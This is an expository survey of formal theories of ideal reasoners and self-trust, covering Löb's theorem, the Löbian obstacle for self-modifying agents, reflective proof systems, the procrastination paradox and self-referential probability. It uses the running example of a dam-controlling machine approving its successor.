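# Formal theories of ideal agents: reasoning, decision and self-trust

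## Ideal reasoners and the meanings of trust

An ideal reasoner is a mathematical model of an agent that meets stated standards of belief or choice, either exactly or in the limit. In logic, the reasoner believes what it can prove. In probability theory, it assigns every claim a number between 0 and 1 and keeps those numbers consistent with one another. In decision theory, it uses such numbers to choose an action. Researchers use these models to find out what a precisely stated standard of good reasoning implies, not to describe how people or computers work.

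Researchers know a good deal about how ideal reasoners handle coins, weather and arithmetic. These reasoners have more trouble reasoning about other reasoners or their own later selves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a practical motive for studying this case. People may build a machine that designs a more intelligent one, and the second machine's behaviour would then depend on how well the first had reasoned about it.

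This section and later ones use the example of a machine that operates the gates of a dam above a town. Its engineers have written a successor, a newer program that reads more gauges and calculates faster, and they let the machine decide whether to hand over control of the gates. In the strictest version, both the machine and its successor may move a gate only after proving that the move will not flood the town.

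### Proofs, consistency and soundness

A formal proof system consists of a set of symbols, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so checking a proof takes no insight.

The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two of them govern addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m), where S(m) means the number after m. The first gives 2 + 0 = 2. The second then gives 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) = S(2) = 3, and 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(3) = 4. Apart from some routine steps, this is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

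The sentence "2 + 2 = 4" is about numbers, while "'2 + 2 = 4' is provable" means that there is a list of steps that proves it. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable", where φ stands for any sentence. Because we can encode a proof as a number and check it by calculation, some sentences of Peano Arithmetic are about what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove. The difference between φ and □φ will matter a great deal later, even though it seems pedantic for 2 + 2 = 4.

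A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as both "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 ≠ 4". An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Peano Arithmetic is therefore consistent if and only if none of its proofs ends in 0 = 1.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. For example, suppose a system's only axiom is "2 + 2 = 5" and its only rule allows swapping the two sides of an equation. It proves only "2 + 2 = 5" and "5 = 2 + 2", which are both false but do not contradict each other.

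The machine at the dam needs its successor's system to be sound. Suppose the successor proves "opening gate 3 will not flood the town". If the system is merely consistent, the machine can infer that it does not also prove the opposite, but opening the gate could still flood the town.

### Coherent probabilities and choice

The machine can rarely prove that a decision about a dam is right. It cannot be certain whether a storm will come, for example, so it has to work with degrees of belief.

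Those degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of "storm" and "no storm" add up to 1.

The classic argument that beliefs should obey these axioms is the Dutch book argument, which treats a probability as a price. An agent that gives a storm a probability of 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price, buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the storm comes. Suppose it also gives "no storm" a probability of 0.6. A bookmaker can then sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays a dollar, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the agent instead gave both outcomes a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the two tickets from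 it for 80 cents and collect the dollar. The agent avoids both losses only if its two probabilities add up to 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss.

Coherence governs beliefs at one moment. The standard rule for changing beliefs is Bayesian updating. When an agent learns B, its new probability for A is its old probability for A and B together, divided by its old probability for B. Suppose the machine starts with a probability of 0.2 for a storm, and believes the barometer falls before 90% of storms and on 10% of dry days. Then the probability of a storm with a falling barometer is 0.18, and that of a dry day with a falling barometer is 0.08. When the barometer falls, the machine's probability for a storm becomes 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. There is a Dutch book argument for this rule too. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski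 and Garrabrant, 2019), updating this way keeps an agent's actions on Monday from conflicting with its actions on Tuesday.

To choose, the agent also needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, opening a gate might waste water worth 10 units whether or not there is a storm, while keeping it shut loses nothing in dry weather and 40 units in a storm. Before the barometer falls, keeping the gate shut has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the machine keeps it shut. After the barometer falls, the expected loss rises to about 28, so the machine opens the gate.

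Soares and Fallenstein point out that the recipe is incomplete. It requires the agent to work out what would happen under each action, including those that the agent, being a deterministic program, will not take. Decision theorists disagree about how to do that, and some of their disagreements come up later.

### Logical omniscience

The definition of π determines the digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰, and a short program would print it, given more time and hardware than anyone will ever have. A sensible person asked for the probability that this digit is 7 would say one in ten.

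A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π cannot assign a probability of one in ten to the claim that a particular digit of π is 7. The probability axioms never allow a consequence to be less probable than what implies it, so the agent must be equally certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of. Either "the digit is 7" follows, and the probability that it is 7 is 1, or "the digit is not 7" follows, and that probability is 0. This reasoning assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

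All the standards above share this assumption in one form or another. Take the Dutch book argument. If the digit is in fact 7, a bookmaker who has done the computation can buy a dollar ticket on 7 from our sensible person for 10 cents, and the seller's loss is guaranteed, since the digit could not have been anything else. But this person has only done less arithmetic than the bookmaker. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, observe that the argument tacitly gives the bookmaker the same knowledge as the agent, as a fair test of rationality should. When the two can differ in how far they have computed, it becomes unclear what "the same knowledge" means. (A later section describes a relaxed standard, which counts only the betting strategies that a bookmaker can compute efficiently.)

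Updating has the same problem. If the coherent agent already gives the true digit of π a probability of 1, then conditioning on the printout of a long computation changes none of its beliefs, and it could never learn anything by calculating. The problem also affects expected utility, because a machine that has to predict the effects of its own flood-control program has to solve a problem much like finding the digit of π.

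Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can represent an observer's uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not the uncertainty of an observer who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell which chute the ball will fall into. This second observer is logically uncertain, and they hold that almost all practical reasoning is of this kind.

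Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to the agent's size relative to its world. They describe Alexei, a video game player who can hold the whole game in his head and is unsure only which game he is playing. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts on, as a real dam controller is, and is therefore smaller than it. She cannot store even one complete and accurate model of that world, let alone every possible one.

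### Three relations under one word

In ordinary speech, trust and trustworthiness are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted, who must at least be competent and willing to do what they are relied on to do. The person who relies (the trustor) can have excellent evidence that the person they rely on (the trustee) is trustworthy and still be let down.

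Most philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. The formal literature contains little about betrayal or goodwill, and its definitions of trust are closer to reliance. These definitions also describe at least three different relations, which is easy to miss because authors call them all "trust".

**Accepting another's conclusions.** The machine learns that the successor has proved that opening gate 3 is safe, and concludes that opening gate 3 is safe. In symbols, the machine passes from □φ to φ, where □φ means that the successor's system proves φ. Much of this work first appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, whose page *Tiling Agents* uses this sense of trust. An agent trusts the agents it gives rise to if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true. The counterpart for probabilities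 is to adopt the successor's forecast upon hearing it.

**Preferring to let another choose.** Here the machine compares deciding for itself with handing the decision to its successor. Before the barometer reading, the machine's best option was to keep the gate shut, with an expected loss of 8. If the successor can tell from its extra gauges whether a storm is coming, and opens the gate only when one is, its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Handing over the decision therefore reduces the expected loss by 6, even though the machine doesn't know whether the gate will open that day.

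**Not preferring to modify another.** Demski and colleagues say that a trustor trusts a trustee when it does not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity, and that any such claim is relative to a set of possible modifications. Their trustor and trustee are "agent-moments", or agents at the instant of a single decision, so the definition covers a machine and its successor as well as one agent on two different days. They also apply it to people. Under this definition, a human trusts an AI system if the human would have no cause to wish that the system had been built differently, and the system trusts a human if it is content to leave the human's decisions alone.

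None of these three kinds of trust guarantees the others. If the successor is a superb forecaster whose engineers told it to maximise revenue from electricity, the machine should believe its forecasts but keep it away from the gates. If the successor instead has the right goal but a known bug that makes it misread one gauge in frost, handing over might still be better than carrying on. Yet the machine would rather repair the bug first, so it does not trust the successor in the sense of Demski and colleagues. If the machine can change the revenue-seeking successor only by disconnecting its rain gauge, it may well prefer to leave the gauge alone. By the definition, it then trusts the successor relative to that one modification, though it would never hand over the gates. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of trust in this sense unless they know which modifications it covers.

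All three relations also depend on what the trustor believes. A machine with foolish beliefs about floods could be satisfied with a successor that floods the town. A theorem that some ideal agent would trust its successor therefore describes the agent's attitude, and showing that the successor is trustworthy requires further argument.

### Relying on a chess player

The machine cannot establish trust in a smarter successor by listing everything the successor will do and approving each item. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. LessWrong's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were no match for Kasparov, so to build a program that could beat him, they had to give up the ability to predict its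 every move. The stronger one believes the program to be, the more confident one is that it will win, and the less confident about what it will play next.

According to Yudkowsky in *Vingean reflection*, the programmers did not rely on the program blindly, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. That knowledge gave them good grounds for the abstract belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end.

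The Vingean principle requires a theory to let an agent trust another without predicting its particular actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named it in 2013 after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter mind would do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, the successor would be in no way smarter. The parent may still be able to predict some of the actions, as a weak chess player can foresee a stronger opponent's forced recapture. The principle also applies to people. Demski and Garrabrant mention a traveller who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a later self.

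A logically omniscient agent cannot satisfy the principle in any interesting way. Demski and Garrabrant explain that for such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which optimal policy that self will follow, so there is nothing left to take on trust. A theory of trust between unequal reasoners must therefore account for reasoners that have not yet worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs.

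In logical models, the principle means that the trustor may describe the trustee's future actions only in general terms, using words like "every" and "some", without naming a specific action. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an informal guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, gives the example of a parent that inspects its offspring's machinery and verifies that the motors start only on receipt of a valid proof. At the dam, the machine would read the successor's code and establish that for every gate movement the successor makes, there is a proof that the movement will not flood the town. The machine could do this without knowing which gates will move or when.

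The machine is trying to conclude that no movement its successor makes will flood the town. To do so, it must infer "the movement is safe" from "there is a proof that the movement is safe". When the successor uses the same proof system as the machine, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this step.

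## Why a consistent proof system cannot vouch for its own proofs

In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to "this sentence is not provable", and showed that a consistent system cannot prove it. Leon Henkin later asked whether a system can prove a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable". Löb's theorem, which applies to far more than Henkin's sentence, showed that it can.

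### Löb's theorem

Let S be a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, and read □φ as "S proves φ". An arrow means "if ... then". The theorem rests on three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If S proves φ, then S proves □φ. A calculation can check any proof, and S can reproduce the calculation.
- **D2.** S proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ, then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
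- **D3.** S proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, but now S itself proves it.

The list does not include □φ → φ, which means that φ is true whenever S proves it. S is sound if □φ → φ is true for every φ. By Löb's theorem, S proves □φ → φ only if S proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that roughly means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". More exactly, S proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Gödel's method supplies such a sentence for any φ. Every sentence has a code number, and a sentence can refer to itself by describing a calculation that produces its own code number, much as a program can print its own text.

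Now suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Then S also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the construction of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. ψ, because line 7 is equivalent to ψ.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by D1.
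10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

These ten lines work for any sentence φ. Let φ be "opening gate 3 will not flood the town". If the machine's system proves "if this system proves that gate 3 is safe, then gate 3 is safe", it also proves that gate 3 is safe, without using any facts about the gate. A system that could prove □φ → φ for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. His sentence is equivalent in S to the statement that S proves it, so S proves that if the sentence is provable, then it holds, and therefore S proves the sentence.

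### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ becomes "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this sentence, S proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system that meets the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Some weaker arithmetics do prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove, for example, that every two numbers have a product.

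The theorem gives no reason to doubt Peano Arithmetic, which mathematicians can prove consistent in ZFC, the usual and much stronger axioms of set theory. It also gives a more realistic example of a consistent but unsound system than the earlier one with "2 + 2 = 5" as its axiom. Adding the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano Arithmetic produces a consistent system, because Peano Arithmetic cannot refute that axiom. The new system is unsound because it proves that Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of 0 = 1, when no such proof exists.

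Even if a consistent system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is sound. Being unable to prove its own soundness matters more for an agent that may act only on what it has proved.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a goal G, such as "the town stays dry", and takes an action b only after proving b → G. Suppose the machine at the dam and its successor both follow this rule, using the same proof system S.

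To hand over the gates, the machine must prove that handing over achieves G. From the successor's code, it can conclude only that □(b → G) holds for every action b the successor takes, but it needs b → G. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □(b → G) → (b → G) only for actions where it can already prove b → G. So it would have to prove b → G separately for each action the successor might take, which the Vingean principle was meant to make unnecessary. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects a machine that changes other parts of itself but keeps its reasoning as it is, because the new version will still reason in S. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes agents that cannot justify even obviously safe changes to their own code.

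The problem arises even before a successor acts. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine whose assistant only looks for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S and that the proof will therefore pass a check, but it still cannot conclude A until it has checked every line. The same problem can arise with the machine's own reasoning, since it might have a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write down.

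An obvious repair is to let the machine act on □A whenever it could act on A. This handles the assistant and the very long proof, but Weaver gives two cases that it misses. In the first, the machine proves "either A, or □A". A ought to be true either way, but the machine has proved neither A nor □A. In the second, it proves "for every number n, S proves A(n)" but cannot infer "for every n, A(n)".

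Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a system could be designed that can always take this last step. Weaver shows that no consistent system can, using an argument from Solomon Feferman's *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962). Let A(n) be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that, for every n, it proves A(n). If n is not such a code number, S can prove this by calculation. If n is one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could then conclude "for every n, A(n)", it would have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

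Telling the machine to ignore the words "S proves" wherever they occur wouldn't work either. Peano Arithmetic proves Gödel's theorem about itself, namely that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting "it proves" in both places leaves "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Despite this obstacle, some properties of a self-modifying system can be proved. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each self-modification carry a proof, so that engineers can establish such properties. For example, a machine can check a proof that its new code never opens gate 3 by more than two metres. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the new code will also decide which proofs to accept, and the old code has to approve those decisions in advance.

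### A chain of weaker successors

The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be Peano Arithmetic, and let S₁ be S₀ together with every statement of the form "if S₀ proves φ, then φ". S₂ extends S₁ in the same way, and so on. A machine that reasons in S₅ can prove S₄ sound, so it can hand over to a successor that uses S₄, which can then hand over to one that uses S₃. After five handovers, the machine in control uses S₀ and cannot approve a successor.

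Each successor may be faster and read more gauges, but it can prove less. Starting at S₁₀₀₀ only delays the last successor. Extending the numbering past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a machine that starts at an infinite level still has only finitely many successors.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions that avoid this descent. One, nicknamed Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff, is an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves the next one sound. There is no bottom level at which the agents run out of successors. The device behind it is easiest to follow in a later variant by Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, in which each system proves only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving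 the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as Peano Arithmetic plus one axiom:

*If n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

For any particular n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n is not such a code number, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But it cannot prove the "if" part for all n at once, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

It remains to show that these systems are themselves consistent, and here Fallenstein puts Gödel's theorem to use:

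- Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest n is the code number of a proof of 0 = 1, and the extra axiom of Tₙ says nothing. Tₙ is then as strong as Peano Arithmetic, Tₙ₋₁ adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, and so on up to T₀. This is an ordinary finite tower, and ZFC can prove all of it consistent.
- So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this is "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
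- Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify that by checking the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

Hence if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and the later systems are too, because a contradiction in any later system would lead to one in the systems before it. They are also sound, since each one's extra axiom is true.

The systems of the original Waterfall are consistent but unsound. The variant achieves soundness by having each agent believe less about its successor. Knowing that the successor is consistent is enough if the goal has the form "X never happens" and a calculation can settle whether X has happened by any given time. Suppose the successor wrongly proves that opening gate 3 will never flood the town. The flood then comes at some definite time, and a calculation up to that time shows it. The successor's system can reproduce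 the calculation, so it proves both that the flood never comes and that it does, which a consistent system cannot do. (The toy system with "2 + 2 = 5" stayed consistent only because it could not do arithmetic.) Consistency does not give the same assurance about goals of the form "Y happens eventually", because no finite wait can refute them.

The agents in this variant lose some strength at each step, because Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, which Tₙ₊₁ itself does not prove. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on their theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of how much a system can prove.

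The other construction of 2013 is called parametric polymorphism. All the agents use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number. The system's statement of its own soundness is slightly weaker than the one Löb's theorem forbids. Roughly, if the system proves something about κ, then the same holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. A machine can therefore rely on its successor's proofs if it replaces κ with κ − 1 in their conclusions. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that an agent never learns anything about κ, so no successor finds that κ was too small, and each can approve another. But it is unclear what κ could be. For an endless chain, it would have to exceed every possible number of hand-overs, which no whole number does. Weaver calls both constructions clever but says that they have a "nonstandard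 flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable.

These agents are also satisficers, which accept any action that provably reaches the goal. A meliorizer is slightly more demanding and acts only if it can improve on a fallback plan. Neither looks for the best action available. A later section covers agents that do.

### Putting off a task forever

The original Waterfall has a defect when the goal is to get something done. Suppose the controller must open a flushing gate once, on any day, to clear silt from behind the dam. On day n it reasons in system Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and it opens the gate unless it can prove that the gate will open on some later day.

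On day n, the controller considers what the controller of day n + 1 will do. If that controller opens the gate, the gate opens after day n. If it leaves the gate shut, its rule implies that Tₙ₊₁ proves the gate will open after day n + 1, and because Tₙ₊₁ is sound, the gate will. The gate therefore opens after day n in either case, and because the controller of day n has proved this, it leaves the gate shut.

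The same reasoning is available every day, so no controller ever opens the gate. Each controller's trust in the next depends on the next one's trust in its own successor. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

Every one of these systems proves that the gate will open, which is false. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each system in an infinite series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is an interpretation of the axioms that contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model the gate does open, on a day whose number is one of the extras. The systems therefore never prove a contradiction, no matter how many days pass without the gate opening.

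A deadline removes the paradox. If the gate must open by day 100, the controller on day 100 cannot leave the task to a successor, so each earlier controller can rely on a chain that ends with the gate opening. Abram Demski's *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and the consistency version of the Waterfall avoid the paradox even without a deadline. In the consistency version, today's controller has to open the gate itself because it cannot infer that the gate will open from knowing that tomorrow's system is consistent.

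Fallenstein and Soares present the two failures as a dilemma for simple approaches based on logic. An agent that trusts its later selves too little cannot approve a harmless change to its code, and one that trusts them too much may never carry out its task. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The next section covers this case.

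### Systems that call their own theorems assertible

Weaver keeps proofs and gives the machine a second notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system. The rules for assertibility include "if A, then A is assertible" but not the converse, "if A is assertible, then A". Weaver omits the converse because accepting it would mean trusting every justification at once, including those that rely on the converse.

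He starts with a system S that extends Peano Arithmetic, then adds the rules for assertibility and an axiom that the other axioms are all assertible. The enlarged system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line. The axioms are assertible, and each step of deduction leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones. So the system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never infers A from "A is assertible".

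The sentence L, "this sentence is not assertible", does not produce a paradox in Weaver's account. If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by the rule above it is assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false, and "L is false" is assertible. Getting from there to a real contradiction would require either the missing converse or the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false), and Weaver assumes neither for sentences about assertibility.

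The machine gets one new rule of action. If A would permit an action, then "A is assertible" also permits it. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers that A is assertible and acts. The rule also handles the machine's own very long proofs, the case of "either A, or □A", and the case in which the machine has proved that S proves A(n) for every n.

Weaver proves that if S is sound, every arithmetic sentence that the enlarged system proves assertible is true. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. When S is Peano Arithmetic plus "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the designers' rule of action would permit the machine to act on it. The designers therefore need grounds for thinking S sound before they write the rule. The machine never proves that the gate is safe, only that "the gate is safe" is assertible, and the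 rule permits it to act on that.

A successor that acts for itself is harder to accommodate, because the machine has to approve all the successor's future judgements together. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act, which would make it another assistant. Alternatively, the machine must prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."), its successor must prove this κ₂ times over, and so on, where each κ is one more than the next. When the machine relies on its successor's proof, it adds one layer of assertibility, which makes up the difference. These constants do not stand for ordinary numbers, because whole numbers cannot go down forever. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

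### Knowing that one knows

The derivation of Löb's theorem also works if □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ", provided that D1, D2 and D3 still hold. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often use logics of knowledge and belief that satisfy all three. In these logics, D3 is called positive introspection, which means that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that these logics collapse once the agent can consider self-referential sentences.

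S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows the axioms, so for every φ it knows "if I know φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every φ, including contradictions. Hintikka's S4 fails in the same way. KD45, a standard logic of belief, has no axiom that beliefs are true, but it does require that the agent never believe a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, that requirement is enough to make the agent believe one. A system by Kraus and Lehmann, which combines knowledge and belief, fails for both reasons.

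A defender of these logics can reply that the logics contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people understand such sentences well, and that game theorists already use one when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". The common knowledge example supports this answer less than it seems to, because the standard logics of common knowledge stay consistent by allowing this harmless form of self-reference without allowing "if I know this sentence, then φ". But an agent that does arithmetic can construct the harmful kind too, so the machine at the dam does face the problem.

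Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics. In both, whatever the agent knows is still true and its beliefs are still consistent, but it may know something without knowing that it knows it. Dropping that requirement, called positive introspection, blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem at line 5. A new axiom ties belief loosely to knowledge. In one version, the agent believes φ only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows φ.

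This does not go far enough for knowledge. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and then the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it. This is the sentence itself, so we have proved it. Both new logics have the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use positive introspection. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. An agent that can form the sentence must give up either the axiom that whatever it knows is true or the rule that it knows whatever the logic proves.

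Ahrenbach mentions the option of dropping the truth axiom and keeping Löb's theorem, but leaves it for others to defend. The logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners of this kind modest. They are confident of the particular beliefs they can prove but make no general claim to be right. A later section explains how modest programs can use Löb's theorem to cooperate with one another.

### Whether accepting a system means accepting its soundness

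People seem able to accept things about a proof system that the system itself cannot prove. A mathematician who uses Peano Arithmetic will usually agree that what it proves is true. Peano Arithmetic does not prove this, but she can add it as an axiom and then accept that the enlarged system is sound as well.

Alan Turing studied what happens when one keeps extending a system in this way in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), and Feferman took the idea much further in a 1962 paper. Their progressions of theories run in the opposite direction from the machine's chain of successors, with each stage adding a statement that the previous stage is consistent or sound. After infinitely many stages, one combines all the theories so far and continues. Turing added consistency statements and found that every true sentence of the form "no number has property P", where a calculation can check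 P for each number, becomes provable soon after the first infinite stage. Feferman added a stronger principle at each stage: if the system proves φ(n) for each number n, then φ(n) holds for every n. With this principle, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of the progression.

The theorems that repeated self-trust yields depend on how we describe the infinite stages. Each description is a program that lists the axioms collected so far, and different programs for the same stage can give systems that prove different things. In Turing's result, the program has the truth of the desired sentence built into it, so only someone who already knows that the sentence is true can tell that the program lists the right axioms. No mechanical procedure picks out the right programs in general, so a machine cannot reach the whole truth about arithmetic simply by repeating the self-trust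 step.

Philosophers disagree about whether the mathematician was obliged to take even the first step. In *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), Feferman asked which further statements a person ought to accept once she has accepted a system, and he used principles of this kind to answer. The view that acceptance carries such a commitment is now known as the implicit commitment thesis. One reason to hold it is that it would be odd to say "I accept all of Peano Arithmetic, but some of its theorems may be false". There is also a short argument that the system is sound: the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. But this argument goes beyond the system, because it uses a concept of truth for the whole language of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define.

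Walter Dean argues against the thesis in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015). Some people accept a system for reasons that support exactly what the system can prove. A finitist, for example, accepts only reasoning about numbers that can be carried out in definite finite steps, and on one well-known analysis a weak system called primitive recursive arithmetic captures all such reasoning. This system cannot prove that it is sound, so the finitist's reasons for accepting it do not support that claim, and she can decline to assert it without incoherence. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza (2019) take an intermediate position. They hold that anyone who accepts a system is committed to some minimal claims, such as that its axioms are true, but that whether she must also accept that all its theorems are true depends on why she accepted the system.

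The dispute matters to the engineers at the dam as well as to philosophers of mathematics. If the engineers tell the machine that S is sound, they give it a stronger system, which it still cannot prove sound. Their own reasons for relying on S may be good, but S does not contain them. It is less clear whether the engineers are under the same restriction. Löb's theorem would apply to a person if a program could list their arithmetical beliefs and those beliefs met the three derivability conditions. Real people overlook consequences of what they believe and take back theorems when someone finds a mistake, so at best they meet those conditions roughly.

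## Agents that assign probabilities to their own beliefs and actions

An agent that works with probabilities only has to give its conclusions reasonable probabilities, not prove them. But if it reasons about itself, some of those conclusions will be about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes problems much like those it causes for proofs.

### The probabilistic liar

Suppose the machine at the dam is coherent, knows each of its probabilities exactly, and reasons in a language that has a symbol for those probabilities. In that language, Gödel's method produces a sentence G equivalent to "my probability for G is below one half".

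- If its probability for G is below one half, the machine is certain of that. But that is equivalent to G, so the machine is certain of G, and its probability for G is 1.
- If its probability for G is one half or more, the machine is certain of that instead. This is equivalent to the negation of G, so its probability for G is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a coherent agent that can form the sentence G cannot know all its own probabilities exactly, however much computing power it has.

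The argument adapts the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", as does Tarski's proof that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) mentions two standard responses to Tarski's theorem. Logicians can define truth for each language in a richer one, or they can leave some sentences neither true nor false. The second response leaves many useful sentences without truth values, along with the paradoxical ones. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* develops a version of the second response for probabilities. For some self-referential sentences, her construction establishes only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

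### Knowing a probability to within any margin

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász chose a different response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Every sentence gets a definite probability, but the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.*

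Here P(φ) is the probability the agent assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the agent's own expression for that number. If the agent assigns a storm probability 0.6, it must be certain that this probability is between 0.59 and 0.61, and also between 0.5999 and 0.6001, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 0.6.

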